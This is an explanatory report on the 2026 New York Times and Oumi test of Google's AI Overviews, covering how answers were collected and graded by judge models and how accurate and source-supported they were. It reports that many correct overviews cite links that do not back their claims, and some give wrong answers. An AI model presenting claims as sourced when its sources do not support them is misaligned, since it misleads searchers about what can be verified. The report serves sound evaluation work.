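# How accurate are Google's AI Overviews? The 2026 test by The New York Times and Oumi

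## What are Google's AI Overviews, and who tested them?

In April 2026, The New York Times published a test of AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its ordinary search results. About nine in ten of the answers were correct, but more than half of the correct ones contained something that the linked web pages did not fully support.

The Times did not run the test itself. It asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to do so, and Oumi put a set of 4,326 short factual questions to Google twice, in October 2025 and in February 2026. The resulting article also appeared in syndication, as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

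### What a searcher sees

An AI Overview is a short text at or near the top of a Google results page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, describes it as a summary that one of Google's Gemini models writes from web pages in Google's index, with links to the pages it used. Most are brief. The February overviews that Oumi analysed claim by claim made about three factual claims each, based on the counts in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, which Webb (2026) published for the company. Google shows only part of the longer overviews until the reader clicks "Show more". Small print under every overview reads, "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses."

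The ranked links still appear further down the page. For decades they were more or less all a search returned. Google chose which pages to list, and searchers decided which to read and trust. With an overview, Google's system reads the pages and gives a single answer. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), of Washington University in St. Louis, regard this change as a large gain in Google's control over what people read. They also point out that people choose to open a chatbot, whereas an overview appears unrequested during an ordinary search. Many readers may not realise that a machine wrote it.

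Oumi tested only AI Overviews, not AI Mode, a separate, chat-style page in Google Search where people can ask follow-up questions, as Owen (2026) explains in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*. Since January 2026, people have been able to go straight from an overview into an AI Mode conversation. In July, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), described the two as one "seamless search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call*.

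### How Google makes an overview

Google says it shows an AI Overview when AI text would add something to the ordinary results and when it has high confidence in the quality of the answer. It holds overviews back on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics. Google does not publish the exact criteria, so Xu and colleagues looked for the pattern by running 55,393 searches and noting which ones produced an overview. Searches phrased as questions produced overviews far more often than strings of keywords.

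Google then retrieves material relevant to the query, using its ranking system and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. For a complicated question, it runs several searches at once and combines the results, a technique it calls query fan-out. Owen gives the example of someone looking for project software that works offline, costs little per seat and connects to the company's customer database. Google can search for each of these three requirements separately. Owen says the weakness is that the combined answer is worded with equal confidence throughout, even where one of the searches found very little.

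Google has customised a Gemini model to write the summary from this material, and links appear alongside the text. The most common type of link Oumi found led to a text fragment, which is a particular passage within a page. Xu and colleagues say the design is meant to let readers trace every claim to a specific source.

Computer scientists call the general method retrieval-augmented generation. The system fetches relevant text and gives it to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from that text. Without retrieval, a language model relies on the information stored in its parameters during training. It has no information about events after its training ended, and no source page to cite for a fact. Retrieval partly fixes both problems, and Google relies on it when arguing that overviews are less likely to contain invented information than ordinary chatbots' answers.

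The available figures loosely fit that argument. When Google tested Gemini 3 by itself, 28% of its output was wrong, according to the Times. Oumi found errors in about 9% of overviews that used the same generation of Gemini with Google's search engine. These were different tests, so the gap between 28% and 9% is only a rough guide to how much retrieval helps. Google also told the newspaper that overviews are more accurate than Gemini working alone.

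Retrieval cannot guarantee a right answer, though, because a page can match the question and still be mistaken or out of date. "Just because it's relevant doesn't mean it's right," the search researcher Chirag Shah said in Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024). The same article gives the example of a technical manual with several editions. An AI system may have trouble identifying the current edition, and it gives a single answer where a person clicking through the results would have noticed that the editions disagree. Errors can also enter at the writing step. Earlier research reviewed by Xu and colleagues found that models working from web text still make things up and cite pages for things the pages do not contain.

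### Launch and reach

Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024. Soon afterward, it generated advice to eat glue and rocks, which set off what Fortune (2025) called an online furor. Domus reported that by July 2024 Google was making technical changes to reduce the errors, partly based on feedback from people who ran searches for the company.

The embarrassment did not delay the expansion for long. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study that counted Overviews in seven countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In July 2025, Pichai told investors that the feature had more than 2 billion monthly users, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai says Google Search's AI Overviews now has over 2 billion* (2025). Google's June 2026 figure was more than 2.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

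These totals are a poor measure of demand, since Google shows overviews by default. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* reports that AI Mode, which searchers open separately, had passed 1 billion monthly users. It also repeats the 2.5 billion figure, and its writer mentions having installed a browser extension that hides AI Overviews. For the question of accuracy, the important number is how many people see these answers, including those who never asked for one.

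### Which models wrote the answers

The Times reported that Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions during the first round of the test, in October 2025, and had upgraded to Gemini 3 by the second round, in February 2026.

Google made that change in stages. It released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and put it into Search the same day, which Fortune noted it had never done with a new model. At first, AI Overviews used a router, software that sorts incoming questions, to send only the most difficult ones to Gemini 3, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. Google made Gemini 3 the default for overviews worldwide on 27 January 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's monthly round-up, *The latest AI news we announced in January*, also reports the change. Oumi's first round therefore came before Gemini 3's public release, and its second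 came within weeks of the full switch.

Google told the technology site Ars Technica that it picks a model for each query, often a Flash model from the faster, lighter line of the Gemini family, so a "default" model does not write every overview. Oumi worked from screenshots of the finished overviews, which don't show which model was used. "Gemini 2" and "Gemini 3" are therefore best taken as names for whatever mix of models Google was running in October and in February. Differences between the two rounds may also partly reflect other changes in Search over those four months.

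The mixture of models has since changed again. On 12 November 2026, Google announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen for Search in *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, a post by its head of product for Search (Stein, 2026). Google called it the biggest model upgrade Search had yet received, according to *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Hydrogen is now the default in AI Mode, but that Google uses it in AI Overviews for the hardest questions. Presumably another model still answers the easier ones. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that an even newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, reached paying subscribers in early December, but in AI Mode.

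The test was run in February 2026, so its figures don't establish the error rate of Google Search at the end of the year. Newer models may have improved the results, but Owen points out that Google gave no accuracy figures for Hydrogen when it announced the upgrade. In the one model change that Oumi measured, the share of correct answers rose, but the share of correct answers with full support from their links fell. Someone would have to run the test again to find out how Hydrogen does on both measures.

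Google's system may write a new answer each time someone enters a query, and the Times warned that two identical searches seconds apart can produce one accurate answer and one inaccurate one. Even that February, someone who repeated one of Oumi's questions could have seen a different answer from the one Oumi graded.

### Oumi and its commission

Oumi is a company that helps people build AI models. It offers an open-source library for developers and an online platform where an AI agent builds a specialised model from a written request. Webb compares the agent to coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor, except that it produces a model instead of a program. The company presents these tools as a way to give the public ownership and control of AI.

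In April 2025 Oumi released HallOumi, a model that checks whether sources support each claim in a piece of AI-written text and explains each result. According to Webb, the Times came across HallOumi, saw that it could do the same for AI Overviews, and asked Oumi to carry out the analysis. Each overview lists its sources, which provide the material a tool like this needs. Checking thousands of overviews by hand against every linked page would have been an enormous job for a newsroom.

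Oumi and the Times both had a stake in the result. Webb also uses the account of the study to advertise Oumi, inviting readers to build models like HallOumi on its platform and casting them as David against Google's Goliath. A finding that Google's answers often go beyond their sources is good publicity for a company with a tool that detects this problem. The Times is a news publisher, and publishers lose visits when searchers stop at the overview. In a field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by more than a third.

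Oumi's motive doesn't make its findings wrong, and Google has at least as much at stake on the other side. It matters more whether outsiders can check the work, and they can only partly do so. Oumi published an outline of its procedure, including several difficulties it had and the results of a small check by hand. But to judge whether sources supported the answers, it used HallOumi++, an improved version of its model that it had not publicly released when Webb's account came out in April 2026.

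## How did Oumi collect and grade the answers?

To score thousands of AI Overviews, Oumi needed thousands of questions with known answers. It took them from SimpleQA, a test OpenAI published in 2024 to measure how accurately language models answer factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that OpenAI used only short questions with a single right answer because a long AI-written text can contain dozens of factual claims that are hard to check.

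### The questions

The people who wrote the questions, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, had to write questions with one indisputable answer. They could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so the question had to specify the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. Each question also had to be answerable by the end of 2023.

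One of the questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. Another asks for the day, month and year when Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. The reference answer is 23 October 2018, so "2018" alone would not be enough.

The trainer who wrote a question supplied a web page that supported the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. After a third trainer checked 1,000 questions, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the set was still faulty.

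OpenAI also wanted the questions to be hard. While writing each one, the trainer saw responses from four OpenAI models, and had to write a different question if all four were right. For most of the project, all four were versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let some easier questions through. Even so, GPT-4o got only 38% of the finished set right, and o1-preview, the best of the eight models in the paper, got 43%.

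Those models had to answer without looking anything up. Google's system has a search engine, so it has to find the fact and read it correctly, which is usually easier. Wikipedia was among the trainers' sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so most of the answers were probably easy to find by searching.

### From search to verdict

Webb describes a pipeline, a series of programs that handled every question the same way. An example question from the Times article, which the Miami Herald carried, is when Bob Marley's home became a museum.

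First, a program opened a web browser and ran the search. Playwright, the standard tool for controlling a browser, set off Google's test for keeping out bots, so Oumi switched to Patchright, a modified version that removes signs of automation. If no overview appeared, the program waited a minute and tried again, up to several times. When one appeared, the program clicked to expand the text, took a screenshot and saved the addresses of the linked pages.

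This is a roundabout way to get the text, but outsiders don't have a better one. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) quotes Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University. Sap called testing through the ordinary search page a good method and the only option, because such products typically don't give researchers more controlled access. It also means that Oumi graded what a searcher would see, except that Oumi always expanded the overview, so its graders read sentences that many searchers never see.

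For the Marley question, the overview gave the year 1987. It linked to a travel blog, Wikipedia's article on the museum and a Facebook post by Marley's daughter Cedella.

Next, an optical character recognition model turned the screenshot into plain text. Almost half of SimpleQA's answers are dates or numbers, so one misread digit could cause a right answer to be graded wrong. Webb says the available models are very good but gives no error rate.

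The program then downloaded the linked pages and looked for the text fragments the links pointed to. Oumi now had both the overview and the passages Google offered as its sources, and could start grading.

GPT-5, a model from OpenAI, graded the overview by comparing it with SimpleQA's reference answer. Other facts in the text didn't affect the grade. The Marley museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to a newspaper report from the next day, so the answer 1987 was wrong. An overview that gave the right year but the wrong street would have counted as correct.

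Oumi used its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported each claim. This check did not use the reference answer. Oumi compared the overview with the text fragments, page titles and page addresses because it assumed Gemini had worked from this material. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may have used other parts of those pages, or pages that Google did not list.

The Marley example shows how the two grades can differ. The Facebook post gave no opening date, the blog was inexact, and the Wikipedia article gave both 1986 and 1987. If the Wikipedia link led to a passage that gave 1987, the overview's answer of "1987" was wrong but supported. Neither Oumi nor the Times has published HallOumi++'s grade for this overview.

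Finally, a person checked a small sample of the two models' verdicts, and Oumi added up the results.

### From 4,326 questions to 158

Oumi ran 4,326 searches in each round but could fully grade far fewer overviews. Its published results for February cover 1,609 overviews, or 37% of the questions. The other questions were left out either because Google showed no overview or because Oumi could not use the links. Webb doesn't say how many were left out for each reason.

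In a separate study, Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 13.7% of trending searches. At the rate for questions, SimpleQA would have produced about 2,800 overviews, and the problem with links would have removed about 1,200 of them. These are rough guesses, and Oumi's retries probably raised both numbers.

Leaving out searches without an overview makes sense for measuring how good the published overviews are. But if Google's system is good at withholding answers that deserve little confidence, it would have done worse on the missing questions, and the results can't be read as Google's score on all of SimpleQA. The retries could have lowered the score, because an overview that appeared only on the fourth attempt was included even though most people would have searched once and never seen it.

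The rule about links was stricter. Oumi kept an overview only if all its links led to text fragments and the program could find each fragment on the page. A single link to a PDF excluded the overview. The Marley overview would have stayed in only if all three of its links passed, including the one to Facebook.

The rule made sense because Oumi wanted to judge each overview against exactly the text that Google had linked to. But it also made Oumi more likely to exclude overviews with many links. If four in five links were usable, for example, Oumi would keep about half of the overviews with three links and about a quarter of those with six. The 1,609 overviews in the sample are therefore probably shorter and simpler than overviews in general. Shorter overviews have fewer claims that could lack support, so the share of ungrounded answers may be higher among the overviews that Oumi left out.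 The effect on accuracy is harder to guess. Facts that appear mainly in scanned reports or PDFs may be harder to get right, and Oumi's sample has few of them.

The comparison between the two rounds uses only the 158 questions, less than 4% of SimpleQA, for which Oumi got a usable overview and usable links in both October and February. The Times reported that ungrounded answers rose from 37% to 56%, which matches Webb's figures for these 158 questions.

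With only 158 questions, the 95% margin of error for a share near one half is about 8 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 points for 1,609 questions. The 158 may also be unusually easy, because Google twice found pages with a clear passage to link to. Gemini 3's overviews were correct for 94% of them and 91% of the larger set, which is consistent with their being easier, though a 3-point gap could also be chance.

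Oumi has not published how many October overviews its 85% accuracy figure is based on. If a question that was usable in October had the same 37% chance as any other of being usable in February, the 158 questions usable in both months would imply about 425 usable overviews in October. The real number could be lower, since a question usable in one month was probably more likely to be usable in the other. The number graded for accuracy alone could also be much higher, because GPT-5 did not need the links to judge whether an answer was correct.

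### Can an AI grade an AI?

Google criticized the use of judge models. A spokesperson told The Deep View, the publication Ortiz wrote for, that the study "uses one AI to grade another". The Times had already acknowledged in its own article that the AI doing the checking can also make mistakes, but said that AI grading was the only efficient way to check so many answers.

Webb calls this "a very sensible question" and concedes that judge models hallucinate and make reasoning errors, as Gemini does. He replies that every measurement has some error, and that experimenters can allow for it if they know its size. Oumi estimated the error by checking some verdicts by hand. Webb also points out that the whole field, including Google, uses judge models, but that doesn't show that these two judges were accurate on this task. The strength of his reply depends on the hand check and on how hard each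 judge's task was.

GPT-5 had the easier task because it was given the reference answer and only needed to check whether the overview contained it. OpenAI grades SimpleQA in much the same way, with a ChatGPT model. Wei and colleagues read 300 of that model's gradings and disagreed with two. GPT-5 is a much newer model, though overviews are longer than the replies OpenAI was grading. Google's competitor OpenAI makes GPT-5, but matching text against a fixed answer leaves little room for bias against Google.

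Oumi's published account of this step still has gaps. Webb names GPT-5 as the judge in the diagram and the main description, but GPT-4 in the passage about the hand check. This is probably a mistake, but if it isn't, the person checked a different model from the one that did the grading. Webb also reports a result for the hand check of support but not for the hand check of correctness.

Webb also doesn't explain how Oumi graded overviews that failed to answer the question. SimpleQA has three grades. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, and "not attempted" if it does neither. A response that names both the right footballer and a wrong one is incorrect, even if it calls the wrong name a guess. Oumi's published results have only two categories, correct and incorrect, which add up to 100%.

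Some overviews are hard to fit into two categories. When Oumi asked what year Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the overview stated that there was no record of it. That could count as a false statement or as a failure to answer. If Oumi put non-answers under "incorrect", then some of the 9% of errors in February were not false statements. If it left them out, the 91% is a share of only the questions that got an answer. If there were 50 such cases, for example, counting them as incorrect would lower the figure to 89%.

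Other testers have found that this choice matters. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), which describes a similar test in Korean, found that the original grading instructions too often led to wrong responses being marked "not attempted", such as irrelevant or nonsensical ones. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* covers the research group's own runs of Google's 1,000-question version. Because the rates of declining to answer had varied widely, the group began telling models in August 2026 not to decline, and it retired the scores it had measured without that instruction. Oumi could not give Google's system such an instruction without changing the search.

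### How good is HallOumi++?

Judging support is harder than matching an answer because the judge has to decide whether a passage establishes a claim. Oumi has published the least about the model that did this, so the best guide to it is its predecessor.

The original HallOumi labels each sentence as supported or unsupported and provides a confidence score and a list of the relevant source sentences (Oumi, 2025). Oumi trained it to make no assumptions, so it labels even a true statement as unsupported if the sources don't support it. According to the model card, Oumi's technical summary of the model, HallOumi is a version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model, further trained on examples that involved a much larger Llama model.

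Oumi built a benchmark of 2,089 cases to measure HallOumi's performance, because it considered most existing benchmarks unreliable. HallOumi's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on supported and unsupported claims, was 74.8%. Random guessing would score 50%. HallOumi beat several much larger models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 67.3% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 52.9%, but it was still wrong about a quarter of the time on average.

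The large Llama model that helped produce HallOumi's training examples also helped label that benchmark, which may have favoured HallOumi. But some of HallOumi's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels. A language expert who annotated 760 of the claims agreed with the labels 94.5% of the time.

Oumi says that HallOumi++ is more accurate, but it has given no score. The new model also uses finer labels, such as "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge" and "lie". Webb does not say how Oumi sorted these into supported and unsupported for the final count. For example, an overview might mention that Bob Marley was a Jamaican musician when no fragment says so. If Oumi treated "common knowledge" as unsupported, that harmless remark alone would make the whole overview ungrounded.

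The hand check is therefore the only published evidence of how well the judge did on real overviews. A person reviewed the judge's verdicts on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Webb does not define these terms. In this field, a false positive is normally a supported claim that the detector flags as unsupported, and a false negative is an unsupported claim that it misses. The 3% must refer to claims, since 3% of 25 overviews is less than one. At three claims per overview, the sample had about 75 claims, so the judge missed one or two.

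Finding no false positives in 25 overviews is weak evidence that the judge rarely makes them. If the judge wrongly flags a share *p* of overviews, the chance that it makes no such mistake in 25 tries is (1 − *p*)^25. That chance is 28% if the true error rate is 5%, and 7% if the rate is 10%. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the true rate after *n* cases without an error could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which is 12% for 25 overviews.

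The upper limit on this error rate may be higher than 12%. The judge can wrongly label an overview as ungrounded only if all its claims are supported. In the February sample, HallOumi++ found full support for 43% of the correct overviews. If the 25 were similar, the judge could have made this mistake on only about 11 of them, and finding no mistakes in 11 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%.

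The headline finding can be corrected for the judge's errors. If the judge flags a share *q* of the correct overviews, catches a share *s* of the truly ungrounded ones, and mistakenly flags a share *f* of the fully supported ones, the true share of ungrounded overviews is (*q* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). HallOumi++ flagged 57% of the correct February overviews. Assuming it catches 97% of the ungrounded ones, the true share is 59% if it mistakenly flags no supported overviews, 53% if it flags 12% of them, and about 45% if it flags 24%.

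So "more than half" could be slightly too high, but the hand check gives no reason to think that the judge's errors account for most of the problem. Webb says that Oumi used a statistical model to put its estimates within an acceptable range, but he doesn't publish the model or the range. Hand-checking a few hundred overviews, including some inaccurate ones, would be a much better test than checking 25.

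## How many answers were right, and how many were backed by their links?

Google's AI Overviews gave the right answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 37% of the correct answers in October were ungrounded, meaning that they made at least one claim the linked sources did not support, and this share rose to 56% in February. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* takes the same four numbers from the Times article.

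The accuracy figures are fairly solid for questions of this kind. The support figures call for more caution because they depend on a strict definition of support and one AI model's judgement, and because it isn't clear which answers the 37% and 56% describe.

### The February count

Webb gives a breakdown for 1,609 February overviews. Of these, 1,472 contained the right answer. In 630 of the correct overviews, or 39% of all 1,609, Oumi's judge model HallOumi++ found support for every claim. The other 842 correct overviews, 52% of all 1,609, contained at least one claim that the judge could not find in the linked text. Another 137, about 9%, had the wrong answer.

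The 91% score has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points either way. This estimate follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the score is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of right answers and *n* is the number of questions. For 91% of 1,609 questions, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. The unrounded score is 91.5%, so the long-run rate on similar questions would be expected to fall between roughly 90% and 93%.

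That margin covers only chance, including random variation in Google's answers, which affects the score in the same way as the random choice of questions. It doesn't allow for grading mistakes by GPT-5, errors in the reference answers, or the many questions that Oumi had to leave out. Miller recommends reducing the noise from varying answers by asking each question several times and averaging the grades. In an example where the chance of a correct answer ranges evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, a second answer to each one cuts the variance of the score by a third. Oumi apparently graded one overview per question in each round, since Webb mentions repeat searches only where something had gone wrong.

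The 85% for October is harder to assess because Oumi has not published the number of overviews behind it. The overlap between the rounds suggests a rough estimate of 425. With that many, the margin of error would be 3.4 points for the October figure and about 3.7 points for the six-point improvement, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

The Decoder points out that the test also had no baseline. Oumi did not measure how often people would have found the right answer from ordinary search results, which contain mistakes too. So we can't tell from the 91% score whether overviews leave searchers better or worse informed than before.

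### One fact for correctness, every claim for support

Oumi marked an overview correct if it got the requested fact right, but grounded only if its links supported every claim. An unsupported sentence about something else could therefore make a correct overview ungrounded.

Suppose an overview answers the question about who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It correctly names Michio Sugeno, links to a list of winners, and adds that he is known for work on fuzzy logic. The list shows his name and the year but doesn't mention fuzzy logic. Under Oumi's definitions, this overview is correct but ungrounded, even though anyone who clicked the link could confirm the answer to their question. An overview that named Sugeno but linked only to a page about a different award would get the same two grades, but its readers couldn't use the link to confirm the name.

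Webb doesn't say how many of the 842 ungrounded answers were of each kind, but the claim counts allow a rough guess. In the correct overviews, a little under a third of claims lacked support. If the links supported the requested fact as often as the average claim, they would have failed to support it in the same share of correct answers. They probably supported it more often, since Google's system had searched for that fact in particular. The Decoder writes that there is often "no way to verify an answer" from the source Google provides, which is true of some of the ungrounded answers but probably not most.

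The narrow definition of correctness can also make AI Overviews look more accurate than they are. Search Engine Land mentions an overview that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. If the question asks only for the age, that overview counts as correct.

None of the published figures measures how many overviews were entirely true, because even a claim supported by its links can be false. If the correctness grades are right, the share is at most 91%, but it could be much lower.

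Google applies much the same rule in its own tools, though rejecting a whole overview over one claim may seem harsh. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* is a guide for developers testing whether a set of texts supports an AI-written answer. For perfect grounding, the texts must wholly support every claim. The guide's example is the sentence "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975". The founders are right but the year is wrong, so the whole sentence counts as ungrounded. In a Google benchmark described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a single informative claim without grounding gets the entire response labelled "not accurate".

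Both of Google's tests exempt statements that need no source. The developer tool, for example, skips sentences like "Here is what I found." It isn't clear whether Oumi did the same for common knowledge.

### Counting claims instead of overviews

Google's developer tool also gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of its claims that are supported. This measure is more lenient, because an answer with one weak claim out of five still scores high. Oumi published a similar figure for the whole February sample. The 1,609 overviews contained 4,876 claims, and HallOumi++ classified 67% of them as supported.

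Correct overviews contained most of the supported claims and most of the unsupported ones. Of all the claims, 63% were supported claims in correct overviews and 29% were unsupported claims in correct overviews. Supported and unsupported claims in incorrect overviews made up 4% each.

These percentages imply that the 842 correct but ungrounded overviews had about 1,400 unsupported claims in total, or an average of 1.7 each. A typical one was therefore a short text with one or two claims that the links didn't back up, rather than an entirely invented answer.

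An overview is fully supported only if every claim in it is supported, so more than half of the correct answers could fall short even though only a third of claims were unsupported. If every claim had a 68% chance of being supported, independently of the others, 68% of overviews with one claim would be fully supported, compared with about 47% of those with two claims, 32% with three and 15% with five. The correct February overviews made about three claims on average, and 43% of them were fully supported. That is higher than the 32% this simple model predicts, presumably because some overviews were very short and because unsupported claims tended to occur together.

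The all-claims measure therefore depends heavily on how long an overview is and how finely the tester divides it. Xu and colleagues split each overview into about 13 small claims on average. They found 11% of claims unsupported, which could be enough to leave most overviews with at least one unsupported claim. The share of ungrounded overviews in one study can't be compared with the share of unsupported claims in another.

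Judging by the claim counts, a reader who finds that a link doesn't back up some detail has reason to be careful, but not much reason to conclude that the main answer is wrong. About half of the claims in incorrect overviews were supported, compared with 68% in correct ones. Unsupported claims were roughly twice as likely as supported ones to come from incorrect overviews, but nearly nine in ten unsupported claims came from correct ones.

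### Was the judge too strict?

All of these support figures depend on HallOumi++. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) at Northwestern University found that the public version of HallOumi is stricter than people. They used it to check overviews about health and also judged 100 of the statements by hand. The human coders found support for 67 of the 100, and HallOumi found support for 54. They disagreed about 19 statements, 16 of which the humans accepted and HallOumi rejected.

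HallOumi rejected 16 of the 67 statements that people considered supported (24%) and accepted 3 of the 33 that people considered unsupported (9%). If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates in Oumi's test, the true share of supported claims would be (0.67 − 0.091)/(0.761 − 0.091), or about 86% instead of 67%, and only about 660 claims would lack support. Even if each of those claims were in a different correct overview, they would affect at most 45% of the correct answers, so "more than half" would be wrong.

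Oumi's own hand check, however, found no wrongly rejected claims. At an error rate of 24%, it should have found a dozen or more. Either HallOumi++ is much better than the public model, at least on short factual answers, or Oumi's reviewer wanted more explicit support than the Northwestern coders did.

Both explanations are plausible. The health overviews averaged 283 words, and people can disagree more about whether a medical page implies a piece of advice than about whether a page gives a date. Oumi's check is more relevant because it covered the same model and kind of question as the test, but it was small and Oumi did it itself. The finding that more than half of the correct answers were ungrounded is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it depends on HallOumi++ being much more accurate than its predecessor was in the Northwestern study.

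### "Trustworthy", and the 50% in Oumi's title

Webb calls an overview trustworthy if it is both correct and fully supported. By that definition, 39% of the February overviews were trustworthy and 61% were not, but the title of Webb's article gives the untrustworthy share as 50%.

Webb doesn't explain the difference. The 50% may be a rounded version of the 52% of overviews that were correct but had an unsupported claim. That would leave out the incorrect answers, which can't be trustworthy by Oumi's definition. The article also says that about half of all overviews contained unsupported facts. The share must be between 52% and 61%, depending on how many of the 137 incorrect overviews had an unsupported claim. Those 137 contained nearly 200 unsupported claims, so quite possibly most of them had at least one. Oumi had a commercial interest in a dramatic result, but the article's title makes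 the result sound milder than Oumi's own count does.

The word "trustworthy" also overstates what Oumi measured, which was closer to whether an answer was right and whether a reader could confirm all of it from the passages Google linked to. An overview that was entirely true could fail because one harmless detail had no source, and one that repeated an incorrect side detail from a linked page could pass.

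### From Gemini 2 to Gemini 3

The table shows Webb's percentages for the 158 questions that Oumi could use in both rounds, with the full February sample alongside. The bottom row is calculated from Webb's counts where they are given, and otherwise from the rows above it.

| | October, 158 shared questions | February, 158 shared questions | February, all 1,609 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% | 9% |
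| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% | 39% |
| Correct, with an unsupported claim | 37% | 56% | 52% |
| Ungrounded share of correct answers | 42% | 60% | 57% |

Because the test had only 158 questions, its rounded percentages can be converted to approximate counts. Google answered about eight more questions correctly in February than in October, but the number of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 82 to 60. The number of correct answers with an unsupported claim rose by about 30.

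Some of these changes could be due to chance. On 158 questions, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the margin is larger for the difference between two shares. Miller's formula for two separate samples gives a margin of about 11 points for the 19-point rise in correct but ungrounded answers, so the true rise could be anywhere from 8 to 30 points. The 14-point fall in fully supported answers could be anywhere from 3 to 25. The 5-point gain in accuracy has a margin of about 6, so on these questions alone, there may have been no real gain.

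Standard formulas like these can give intervals that are too narrow for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated test results with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more reliable when there are few questions or when scores are close to 0% or 100%. For the share of answers that were correct but ungrounded, the Wilson interval is about 30% to 45% in October and about 48% to 63% in February. The two ranges don't overlap, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were included.

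Oumi could make the comparison more precise with data it already has. Both rounds used the same questions, so Miller would look at how each question's grade changed. The accuracy gain might have come from eight wrong answers that became right, with no changes in the other direction. If changes were equally likely either way, a result that lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time. But the same net gain of eight could also come from 18 wrong answers becoming right and 10 right answers becoming wrong, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Webb gives only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

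If the rise in ungrounded answers is real, it may be because Gemini 3's overviews made more claims, rather than because each claim was less likely to be supported. Suppose three-quarters of claims had support in both rounds, and the chances were independent. Then 56% of overviews with two claims would be fully supported, but only 42% of those with three. Among the correct answers to the shared questions, the actual share fell from about 58% to 40%, so one extra claim per overview could account for most of the change. Webb doesn't give the number of claims for each round, but Oumi could easily check this. Webb tentatively suggests instead that models that reason at length before answering may hallucinate more often.

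The reason for the decline matters little to a reader who wants to check everything in an overview, because a longer answer with more unsupported claims is harder to confirm. It matters more for judging the model. If each claim Gemini 3 made was just as likely to be supported by its sources as before, Google could reverse the decline by making overviews shorter.

### Which answers do the 37% and 56% describe?

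In Webb's results for the 158 shared questions, the matching 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, including wrong ones. The Decoder and Search Engine Land both report these percentages as shares of the correct answers. If the Times took its figures from this small set, someone changed what they were percentages of. As shares of the correct answers, they should have been about 42% and 60%.

This is an inference from matching numbers, and the Times's description could still be accurate. In the full February sample, 842 of the 1,472 correct answers (57%) were ungrounded, and a slightly earlier version of that count could have come out at 56%. The 37% could likewise be the share of correct answers that were ungrounded in a larger October sample that Oumi hasn't published. The match with the 158 questions would then be a coincidence. But both figures match to the exact percentage point, which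 makes a mix-up over the denominator more likely.

If so, the Times combined results from two sets of questions. Its accuracy figures of 85% and 91% can't come from the shared set, where the scores were 89% and 94%. Its support figures would come only from the shared set and would describe fewer than 160 answers in each round, though news reports present them alongside a total of 4,326 searches.

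The mistake would have made Google look slightly better, since the corrected shares are four or five points higher. The corrected increase would be 18 points instead of 19. For February, the larger sample gives a better estimate, with 57% of correct answers ungrounded and a sampling margin of about 2.5 points. For October, Oumi has published only the smaller sample, where the figure is about 42%, plus or minus 8 points.

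## What kinds of mistakes did the answers contain?

An AI Overview can be wrong because its source pages are poor or because the model misreads good ones. Oumi's February sample contained 137 wrong answers, but neither Oumi nor the Times has published a breakdown of their causes.

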